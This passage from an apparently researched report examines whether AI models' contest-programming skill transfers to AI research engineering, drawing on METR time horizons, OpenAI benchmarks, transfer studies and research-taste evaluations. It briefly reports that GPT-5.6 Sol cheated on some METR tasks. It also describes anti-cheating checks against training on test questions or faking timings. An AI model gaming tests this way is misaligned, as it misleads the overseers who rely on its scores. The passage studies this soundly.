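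GPT-5.5 was also less reliable on the longer tasks in the debugging test. OpenAI grouped the tasks by a very rough estimate of how long an experienced researcher would have needed. For this analysis, it counted any help that would let the researcher continue as a success, including a partial explanation of the cause, but the success rate still fell on the longest tasks. This fits the pattern in METR's results, and the debugging problems are closer to the work of an AI laboratory than METR's tasks.

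In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, equivalent to 32 of 41 bugs. OpenAI said the score was below the level it would treat as a sign of High capability, and that the model still failed on some problems that researchers can solve. Even so, a rise from about half to more than three quarters within the year is fast progress on work that contests don't cover.

Both tests make the job easier by giving the model the evidence that the researchers had collected and letting it know that there is something to find. The engineer with the failed training run had to produce that evidence first. A model that can find the cause in a complete set of files might still choose the wrong experiments if it had to produce those files itself.

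### When the tests became too easy

In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, only slightly above GPT-5's. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

By the formula, with a slope of 0.6, a model with a horizon of 71 hours should succeed on 78% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a horizon of 200 hours on 90%. If METR had ten tasks of that length, the second model would succeed on about one more than the first. METR would need many more long tasks to tell the two apart, and professionals would have to work for days or weeks on each task to establish how long it takes.

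The 71-hour figure is METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five working years). METR (2026) explained that the model had cheated on some tasks, and that discarding those attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

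Even the low end of the range, 13 hours, is almost six times the horizon of GPT-5, which was less than a year old. If the slope stayed at 0.6, a model with a 13-hour horizon would succeed on about 60% of 8-hour tasks, compared with 25% for GPT-5. The models had therefore improved a great deal on long, well-specified tasks, though the exact amount was unknown.

METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research and development, a judgment based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models had reached the High level in AI self-improvement. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said that when benchmarks like its own were misleading about real-world ability, they had tended to overstate it.

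OpenAI's older tests were also becoming less useful. Monorepo-Bench, the successor to the pull-request test, had the same design and used code from one large internal repository. By the time of GPT-5.6, models were doing so well on it that their scores barely differed, and OpenAI dropped it from its main set. The test that had become too easy covered the part of research engineering most like a contest, with a written description and hidden tests.

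For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used longer tasks in which the agent runs its own experiments. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent receives a small language model that has had only its basic training, and has five hours on one GPU to improve its score on a given test, such as school mathematics or writing code. The agent chooses the data and the training method. Its score is the share of the gap it closes between the original model and a version that professionals have trained further. If the original scores 20 points, the professionals' version 70 and the agent's version 50, the agent gets 0.6. The benchmark has 12 combinations of model and test. Another language model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions.

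OpenAI also revised MLE-bench. The new version has 72 problems, including some from competitions in 2025 and 2026. The agent can submit up to three times and see its score on the hidden data, which makes the benchmark more like the IOI. OpenAI ranks each result against strong solutions that it produced by using much more computation on the same problem.

In the KernelGen 1P test, an agent must write fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. The chips are unfamiliar, so the agent has to learn how they behave and can't rely only on code it has seen before. The agent has tests for correctness and speed, and must not take shortcuts such as moving the calculation to another processor or faking the timing. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra performed strongly.

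In the NanoGPT test, the agent gets one GPU and a program that trains a small language model, and has to train the model to a set quality as quickly as possible. The score is the fraction of the original training time that it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

These tasks test much that contests leave out, including deciding which experiments to run, interpreting noisy results and stopping before time runs out. But the agent still has a number to improve, and failed attempts cost little. At $2 per GPU-hour, a five-hour attempt on one GPU costs $10, and 200 attempts cost $2,000. OpenAI cautioned that success in the NanoGPT test does not demonstrate the ability to design and operate a training run at the scale of its largest models.

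## Does skill at contests carry over to engineering?

AI models improved at programming contests and engineering tests during the same few years. Practice at contests may have made them better at engineering, or companies may have trained them for both. Employers have long wondered whether contest skill carries over in people, since some look for contest winners when they hire programmers.

### Contest winners at Google

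Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google, said in a talk that the company had studied which traits predict how well its employees do their jobs. To his surprise, winning a programming contest was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job", as quoted in a Codeforces post by the user Arpa. According to *Berkson's paradox* (2015), Norvig suggested this was because winners are used to hacking a solution together quickly and moving on.

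Programmers kept repeating the remark for years, but Norvig withdrew it around the end of 2020. According to his correction, quoted in a comment under Arpa's post, the correlation had appeared in a small early data set and disappeared when more data came in. He concluded that anyone who studies many rare events will find some chance correlations "about which you can make up a story".

Bartholomew Furrow, who used to lead the engineering of Google's own contest, Code Jam, argues in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017) that the study had other weaknesses. He dates it to the mid-2000s and says it recorded only whether people had taken part in contests, so it counted the winner of a major tournament the same as someone who had lost a regional round. He adds that its statistical model could score a whole person but could not isolate the effect of one trait, because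 the traits were related.

Even a solid correlation among Google's employees would have been a poor guide to programmers in general, because Google had picked those employees partly for their contest results. Furrow, for example, had a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Code Jam, and got an internship there after one phone interview.

In a small example of such hiring, nine people apply to a company. Each has a rating from 1 to 3 for contests and another for engineering, and every combination of ratings occurs once. The company hires everyone whose two ratings add up to at least 4.

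| Contest rating | Engineering ratings of applicants | Average | Engineering ratings of those hired | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

The two skills are unrelated among the applicants, but among the six people hired, the best contestants are the worst engineers on average, and the correlation is −0.5. The hiring process created this correlation, and practising for contests made nobody a worse engineer. The company turned away people who were weak at both skills, so anyone it hired with a low contest rating had to be a good engineer. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

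Erik Bernhardsson applied the idea to Google in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job* (2015). Bernhardsson simulated applicants whose contest skill was slightly positively correlated with the skill that mattered. Among hires, the correlation was still positive, at almost 0.2, when the simulated company hired perfectly, but it became negative when the company gave contests too much weight. In a second post, *How to hire smarter than the market* (2020), Bernhardsson added that other employers make the effect stronger, because people who excel at both skills can choose where they work.

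The same reasoning applies to Norvig's corrected result. Suppose the example has four applicants for each of the three combinations with equal ratings, and one for each of the other six. The correlation is 0.5 among all 18 applicants but almost zero among the 12 the company hires. So Google's employees could have shown no correlation even if good contestants in general tend to be better engineers.

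Contestants disagree about what they took from contests into their jobs. One commenter under Arpa's post won the 2014 ICPC World Finals and then spent six and a half years developing databases for VK, a Russian social network. The commenter found binary search, which beginners learn early, the most useful algorithm there, but thought studying harder algorithms had still been worthwhile because it makes new ones easier to learn and gives a sense of what is possible. Bad habits from contests, such as one-letter variable names, went away quickly once people had to read a lot of other people's code.

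### Why people are a poor guide to models

If contest medallists do tend to be good engineers, the reason may be something that came before the medal, such as quick learning or years of programming for fun. A model can reach the same score in a different way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, made this point in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). Sutskever described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

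The published numbers support that description. A student who solved ten problems a day would need about six years to finish the 22,000 that Ficek and colleagues collected. Their small model trained on an average of about 55 worked solutions per problem and went through the whole set three times. A student who won gold after that much practice would have shown less talent than one who won after 100 hours.

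The analogy has a weakness, though. The first student can't reuse those 10,000 hours to learn to maintain a large program. A developer can use more computing power to train the same model on both contest problems and real repositories, so heavy practice doesn't have to make a model narrow.

Correlations among employees also miss the abilities that all the employees share. Everyone at Google could remember last week's meeting, ask a colleague why the code looked odd and notice that a job was taking too long. These abilities are important in engineering, but if every employee had enough of each, they could not explain why some did better than others. A model may win a medal and still lack one of these abilities, a problem that no study of employees would have revealed.

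### Scores that rise together

The companies' descriptions of their contest systems suggest the skill is general. In the statement that Willison quoted, OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said the ICPC entry used "general-purpose reasoning models" and that the company had trained none of them specifically for the ICPC. Google DeepMind also entered a general system. At the IOI, OpenAI's general system did far better than the one the company had tuned for the contest a year earlier.

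A general-purpose model's training may still include many contest problems. OpenAI said it did no special training for one event, but the ordinary training of all its models could have included contest problems, and Google DeepMind acknowledged training on very hard programming problems. The companies' statements show that one model can be good at contests and useful for other work, but not that its skill at contests made it useful for that work.

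*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* offers more direct evidence. In it, OpenAI tested its models on two sets of engineering tasks as well as on contests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and HackerRank Astra has 65 projects that involve several files and common web development tools. Astra gives the model no public tests, so a system can't use them to filter its attempts as o1-ioi did on Codeforces.

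| Model | Codeforces rating | Astra projects completed at the first attempt | Gain on SWE-bench Verified over the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | About 51% | |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | About 61% | 8.1 points |
| o1 | 1,673 | 63.9% | 8.6 points |
| o3 | 2,724 | Not reported | 22.8 points |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose nearly in proportion to contest performance, by about two points for every 100 points of Codeforces rating. Astra scores rose less regularly. The Codeforces rating increased by more than 400 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview and again from o1-preview to o1, but the Astra score rose by 10 points the first time and only 3 the second.

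OpenAI concluded that better reasoning helps beyond contests, in real tasks such as software engineering. That is a fair reading, but the comparison can't separate the effect of contest practice from everything else that changed. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1 and did not publish the training tasks. If those tasks included both contest problems and software repairs, both scores would have gone up even without transfer (improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another). Testing both o1 and o1-ioi on SWE-bench Verified would have helped settle this by showing how o1-ioi's extra programming training affected its engineering, but the paper reports only contest results for o1-ioi.

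Across the industry, models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's mathematics score is therefore almost as good a guide to its coding as another coding test.

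Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that the models with METR time horizons range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Many pairs of benchmarks also have only a few models in common. Correlations among models of the same age would be more informative, since a contest medallist is already known to be better than GPT-2 XL.

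Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, including 0.28 for a mock mathematics contest and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, so it works as a measure of general capability.

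The second sum was much weaker and barely distinguishable from chance. It gave high scores to models that were good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scores all went to Claude models from Anthropic. GPT-5 was at the opposite end, so despite its success at the ICPC finals, it was weak for its overall level at agentic work, the kind that most resembles an engineer's.

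### Gold from contest practice

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for why models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so a developer who improves it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and have to be improved one by one, but developers work on all of them because their customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

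NVIDIA's small contest model suggests that strong contest results can come from training specifically for contests. It uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, but it reached gold-medal level on the IOI 2025 tasks through contest training, repeated attempts and feedback. Ficek and colleagues also compared it with the general version of NVIDIA's much larger model, allowing each one answer per problem. The small model earned 48.5% of the points on the IOI tasks, against 45.5% for the larger model, and solved 51.0% of the ICPC problems, against 54.0%. Before its contest training, the small model had solved only 16.9% of the ICPC problems.

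Two models can have nearly the same contest scores after very different training, so the scores alone don't show which is the specialist. The researchers warn that their findings may not generalize beyond competitive programming. They report no engineering tests, so the small model may have become better at engineering, worse, or neither. It also started out as a general model, so its medal doesn't prove that a system with no engineering ability could win gold. But most of its rise to gold level came from contest practice and the judges' feedback, so a medal is weak evidence of any other skill when the training is unknown.

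Sutskever believes that companies often train models for particular tests. He told Patel in an interview that companies have teams creating new reinforcement learning tasks, and that these teams take inspiration from the benchmarks on which the company wants a new model to look good. If models also generalize poorly, this would explain why they do so well on hard tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary use. He gave the example of a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

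Patel saw two possible responses. Developers could add training tasks for everything they care about, including judgement about how to improve a code base, or they could look for a training method in which learning one task improves performance on others. The first approach is expensive but needs no new discovery. Epoch AI sees no limit to it in principle, and expects models to keep improving broadly as long as companies can pay for data and computation.

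### Training on one and testing on the other

To test transfer directly, researchers would train a model only on contest problems and measure its engineering skill before and after. *Nemotron-Cascade* comes close to this. NVIDIA's researchers trained three models with 8 or 14 billion parameters in separate stages of reinforcement learning and tested them after each stage. The fourth stage used 9,800 problems, all from contests, and rewarded a program only if it passed every test.

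As intended, that stage raised the three models' contest scores, by 2.9, 4.1 and 2.4 points on a recent version of LiveCodeBench. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, changed by 0.8, 1.0 and −0.1 points. The average gain was about 3.1 points on contests and 0.6 on repairs. The SWE-bench scores are averages over four attempts at each of the 500 repairs, so changes this small could be chance.

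To show what a larger effect looks like, the table lists how much each of the other stages changed the score on SWE-bench Verified, in percentage points. The "two-mode" model can answer with or without long reasoning.

| Training stage, in order | 8B reasoning model | 8B two-mode model | 14B reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | +3.1 | +2.1 | +4.3 |
| Following exact instructions | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
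| Mathematics | +0.1 | +2.3 | +1.3 |
| Contest programming | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.1 |

The first stage helped software repair most, although the researchers had removed all mathematics and contest problems from it. It also raised contest scores by 9 to 11 points, far more than the later contest stage did. The researchers explain that it made the models less rambling and repetitive, so they could get further within the limit on answer length. Some skills clearly carry over from one kind of task to another, but in this experiment the useful ones came mostly from training on things other than contests.

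The result may understate what contest training can do. The contest stage came after three other stages, which may already have produced the easiest gains. Before any reinforcement learning, the models had also been trained on a large set of software repairs, so contest training may have added little to their skill at that work. These small models may also generalize less well than the much larger ones that won medals.

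The weak transfer is more striking because the models did not have to explore a repository with tools or decide what to do next. Software around them split the job into finding the right files, writing the change and testing it, and the model only had to produce text for each part. Writing a correct change from a given description is about as close to a contest problem as software engineering gets, and there was still little sign of a benefit. The researchers followed the contest stage with a separate one for software engineering. The benchmark consists of bug fixes, so the result doesn't show whether contest practice helps with running experiments or diagnosing a failed training run.

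Training methods have carried over more clearly than skill. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes contest problems as a "playground" for developing these methods with few resources. GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem, came from work on mathematics, and researchers later used it for software engineering in a system called SWE-RL. Running the code of real projects took too many resources, so they changed the reward to measure how closely the text of the model's change matched the text of a person's change. A laboratory that does well at contests may therefore have training methods that will also help with engineering, once it has suitable tasks to use them on.

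In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks, and it improved on all six outside benchmarks they tested. The three work at Surge AI, which had experts write the tasks. In 1,000 of the tasks the model had to change a real repository, and in the other 700 it had to produce something in a working computer environment.

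On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. On DeepSWE, which tests adding features to existing projects, it rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. SWE-Marathon has 20 very large jobs, including some in machine-learning engineering, and experts estimate that the longest would take a person 400 hours. The model went from completing one of them to completing five. Four extra jobs in a single run is weak evidence on its own, but the combined improvement across all the benchmarks was too large to plausibly be chance.

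Mehta and colleagues' reward scheme helps explain why this training carried over. On a repository task, a model that met 3 of 12 requirements received a reward of 0.25, much as an IOI contestant earns points for subtasks. But it received nothing if it broke anything that had worked before, even if it met all 12 requirements. Before the training, half of the model's failed attempts on DeepSWE passed at least 86% of the tests for the new feature. The model could usually do most of the job but dropped a requirement, damaged existing code, tested only the cases its program already handled, or relied on an unchecked assumption.

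Contests can teach some of these habits. OpenAI's o3 learned to check a fast program's output against a slow one's, and programs that overlook a special case fail hidden tests. But contestants start from an empty file, so they aren't rewarded for leaving existing code intact.

Surge AI's results cannot be fairly compared with NVIDIA's, because Kimi K2.7 Code is far larger than the Nemotron models and the benchmarks differ. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that expert-written tasks are valuable. Still, the two experiments together support the view that training carries over best to work with similar demands, and that contests have too little in common with engineering for contest training to improve engineering skill much.

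Skill can carry over even between different subjects. Mehta and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which their group trained a model on long office tasks that required several tools. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, although the training included no software engineering.

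## Which parts of research engineering resemble a contest?

If training carries over best to work with similar demands, the value of contest skill to an AI laboratory depends on how much of its work resembles a contest. The closest match is work in which a program can quickly score each attempt, such as making a GPU kernel faster. But IOI and ICPC problems have exact answers, while nobody knows in advance how fast a kernel can get. Heuristic contests are closer to this kind of engineering because their organizers expect no perfect answer and rank programs by a numerical score.

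### Robots on a grid

The contest site AtCoder holds yearly world finals in Tokyo, with one division for problems that have exact answers and another for heuristic problems. On 16 July 2025, an OpenAI model competed against 12 people in the heuristic final, with ten hours to work on a single problem. OpenAI was also the sponsor, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025).

The task, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*, was to move between 10 and 100 robots across a 30-by-30 grid, each to its own destination, with as few commands as possible. Before the first move, the contestant's program could add walls and divide the robots into groups. Each command then moved one robot or one group one square in a given direction, except that any robot blocked by a wall stayed where it was.

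Suppose one robot has to go five squares to the right and another, in a different row, only three. Moving them separately takes eight commands. If the program groups them and adds a wall just past the second robot's destination, five commands are enough, because the wall stops the second robot while the first carries on. The grid has 1,740 places for a wall, which allows more than 10^500 layouts, and the program has two seconds to choose one and plan every move.

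Contestants could submit a new program every five minutes and see how it ranked on 50 test cases. Their last program then ran on 2,000 new cases, each worth up to a billion points. On a case where the best contestant's program used 100 commands, a program that used 125 received 800 million points.

Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won with about 1.81 trillion points, and OpenAI's model came second with 1.65 trillion. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts the margin at 9.5%. On average, Dębiak earned 91% of the possible points per case and the model earned 83%. The model had led for most of the ten hours. Dębiak said afterwards that the contest had left him "completely exhausted".

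A year later the model's successor won easily. The organizers had extended the heuristic final to two days and chosen a problem meant to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

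OpenAI's system also entered the algorithm final, where problems have exact answers, and solved all five in seven hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system scored 8,300 points and the best person scored 4,300. No person solved Problem C, which the system finished quickly. The point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) imply that the runner-up solved Problem D, which took the system about three hours. As at the ICPC, the hardest problems for people and for AI were different.

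Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a little software around it to use more test-time compute. Minaiev also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

### Hundreds of attempts at one program

The heuristic wins matter more for engineering, and *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) helps explain them. It turns 40 past AtCoder heuristic contests into a test for AI, with tasks such as planning delivery routes. It measures performance on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 3,500, on which human contestants average 1,260.

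OpenAI's o4-mini scored an average of 841 with essentially one attempt at each problem. Given four hours to test and revise its program, it averaged 1,520, better than about three quarters of the contestants. It wrote more than 100 programs in that time, far more than a person could.

Its results were less consistent than those of people with a similar overall rating. It did exceptionally well on 5% of the problems, slightly more often than they did, but it reached a solid score of 1,600 on only a third, while they did so on more than half. It was strongest on problems that suit simulated annealing, a standard technique that makes small random changes to a complete solution and keeps the ones that help. Early on, the technique also accepts some changes that make the solution worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.

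The model also did better in contests that had lasted about four hours, where it averaged 1,677, than in those that had lasted a week or two, where it averaged 1,307. Imajuku and colleagues attribute the difference to the more sophisticated solutions that people find in long contests. But the model had only four hours in both cases, so lack of time may explain some of the difference.

The Japanese company Sakana AI built a more elaborate system, ALE-Agent, that develops many programs in parallel. In December 2025 it beat 804 people in a four-hour AtCoder contest about investing in machines that build other machines. Sakana AI reports that the agent called two language models almost 4,800 times and cost about $1,300 to run.

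Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had thought a high score would require a kind of insight from experiments that language models usually lack. The agent's logs contained no such insight, and Nochide judged that people were still better at it. The agent won by trying a huge number of promising variations, including a clever form of simulated annealing that nobody had foreseen. Across all its contests, though, its rating would have placed it only 66th among active users. The 2026 final suggests that models have since become much stronger when given two days to work, but a single problem tells us little about their consistency.

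### Engineering with a score

Google had already used a similar method on its own systems. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, another program scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for the next changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications. This sped up one of the kernels used in Gemini's training by 23% and cut the total training time by 1%.

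Those two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time, so further work on it could save at most another few per cent. But on the $96,000-a-day training run in the earlier example, even 1% would save $960 a day, and the largest companies spend far more. Google DeepMind also said that AlphaEvolve reduced the engineering time for such work from weeks to days.

Anthropic encountered the same ability when hiring performance engineers. Applicants were given a take-home test in which they had to speed up a program on a simulated chip. Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants within the time limit, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, matched the best of them. People with much more time could still beat Opus 4.5. Anthropic could no longer use the realistic test to identify strong applicants, so it switched to stranger puzzles that were less like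 the job.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was doing well on kernels for unfamiliar chips and on cutting the time to train a small language model.

These jobs resemble a heuristic contest in more ways than having a numerical score. The engineer can run a new kernel in moments and compare its output with the old kernel's, so it is practical to make hundreds of attempts. The score is also close to what the company wants. If a kernel gives the right results and runs faster on the sizes the model uses, the company has little reason to reject it.

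### Giving alignment failures a score

People can sometimes make research more like a contest by choosing a number for AI to improve. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, often lacks such a number. But public benchmarks measure some failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

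*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents working on ten alignment failures in small models. The agents proposed training methods and data, trained a model, looked at its scores and tried again. They had to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Without the requirement to preserve abilities, they could have made a model safe against jailbreaks by teaching it to refuse everything.

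The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. The agents tested their methods repeatedly, so part of their advantage may come from the number of attempts rather than the quality of each idea.

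An agent that optimizes a benchmark may find a way to raise the score without fixing the problem. Chen and colleagues tested the best methods on benchmarks that the agents had not used. They also used Petri, a tool that puts a model through long simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The methods still worked, including on models up to 4.7 times as large, which makes it much less likely that the agents had only gamed the original tests.

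An earlier experiment had an even simpler target. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The score was 1 if the strong model did as well as one trained on the correct answers. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of research. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

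In both studies, people had chosen the problem and decided how to measure success before the agents began. The agents still had to come up with training methods, which is more open-ended than speeding up a kernel. But they could find out whether an idea worked by running it, and a failed idea on a small model used few resources.

### How much of the work has a score?

The table applies the same test to some common engineering jobs. The times are rough and depend on the size of the model.

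| Job | What a program can score | Time per check | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | Running time, if the results match | Seconds to minutes | Which kernels are worth the effort |
| Improving a small model | Loss or benchmark scores | Minutes to hours | Whether the gain will hold in a larger model |
| Building a data pipeline | Whether the code runs and its output has the right form | Minutes for the code, weeks for the effect on a model | Which data to include |
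| Reproducing a paper | Distance from the published result | Hours to days | Whether a difference comes from a bug, a missing detail or chance |
| Fixing a failed training run | Whether the loss keeps falling | Hours to weeks | What went wrong and whether the repair did harm |

The first two jobs closely resemble a heuristic contest. The others include some tasks that do too, such as writing code for a data pipeline whose output someone has already specified.

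The share of time spent on work that can be scored quickly varies between teams. A performance engineer may work almost entirely on kernels, while a colleague in charge of a large training run may have few tasks with a quick score. If scored work takes half of a team's time, AI that did it instantly would only double the team's speed. Larger gains would require AI to help with the other half too, including choosing what to try.

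### Choosing experiments

Researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into picking problems worth solving, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It tests only the last two, on eight research tasks that include selecting training data and protecting a model against hostile prompts.

To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the model under test describe experiments in words, while a second AI agent wrote and ran the code. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU, within 120 hours overall. They compared the models with the best expert attempt.

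The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and most of the difference was the expert's pay.

The multiplier measures how soon a model catches up with the expert, not how far it gets beyond that point. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results relative to the expert's has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

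The models mostly won by combining and adapting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model examine 540 of the final submissions for ideas with no precedent in the literature, and it found none. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so these tasks give no evidence that people are more inventive.

People were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated a training run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Research engineers have to make the same judgment when an ablation changes a score by six points and the cause could be chance.

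Jaffe and Sherburn rate TasteVal's tasks as messier than METR's, but the tasks come with a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. To see how much the score helped, the researchers hid it and the method of calculating it on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores. Without scores, both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it thought was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data, which was often a poor guide. Models may therefore also be getting better at finding a measure of success when nobody provides one.

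### Choosing projects

TasteVal leaves out one part of research taste, which is choosing a problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to it by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Another researcher would agree with them on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%.

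Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who worked separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimated the 77% figure from the scores of researchers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

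Almost all the other models scored so close to 50% that they could have been guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the failures look like bias rather than ignorance. Models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that came from the same question. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Better instructions or training might fix such a bias fairly easily.

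A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also disputed the human figure of 77%, because the researchers had discussed and revised their scores and the models could not. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, researchers had agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The reply was that both points were correct, but that the fair way to give a model more thought is to raise its reasoning effort. Doing so raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, still well below the human figure.

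TasteVal and TASTE can both be right, because they test different skills. In TasteVal, a model that has a bad idea loses a few GPU-hours, sees the result and tries something else. In TASTE, a model has to judge a whole project from a description, without running anything. Models find it hard to predict results even when they can see earlier experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the score of the next experiment in a series. The best model closed only about half the gap in accuracy between simply repeating the last score and the best prediction that random variation allows.

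The tests also define success differently. TasteVal checks whether an experiment led to a better result, and TASTE checks whether a model's judgments match the experts'. If the experts underrate a proposal that would have worked, a model that correctly rates it higher loses marks. So TASTE is evidence that models can't yet stand in for experienced reviewers, but weaker evidence that they would choose worse projects.

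To find out, someone would have to carry out the proposals and compare the results. The 92 pairs draw on 50 proposals, modelled on projects from a four-month research fellowship. At four months each, the proposals would take one researcher almost 17 years, and people might still disagree about which results were more useful.

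## What did the medals change in forecasts of automated AI research, and what has happened since?

The programming medals seem to have changed few forecasts by themselves. People who publicly revised their views mostly pointed to mathematics or to data from inside AI laboratories. That data became much stronger in 2026. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Forecasters still disagreed about whether AI could do open-ended work, such as choosing a project, and about how much research could speed up if it couldn't.

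### What did forecasters expect?

Forecasters had underestimated AI at the olympiads, at least in mathematics. In 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky each estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament the same year, people with a record of accurate predictions put it at 2.3% on average, and specialists put it at 8.6%. OpenAI's model reached gold in July 2025, a few weeks before the company entered the same model in the IOI.

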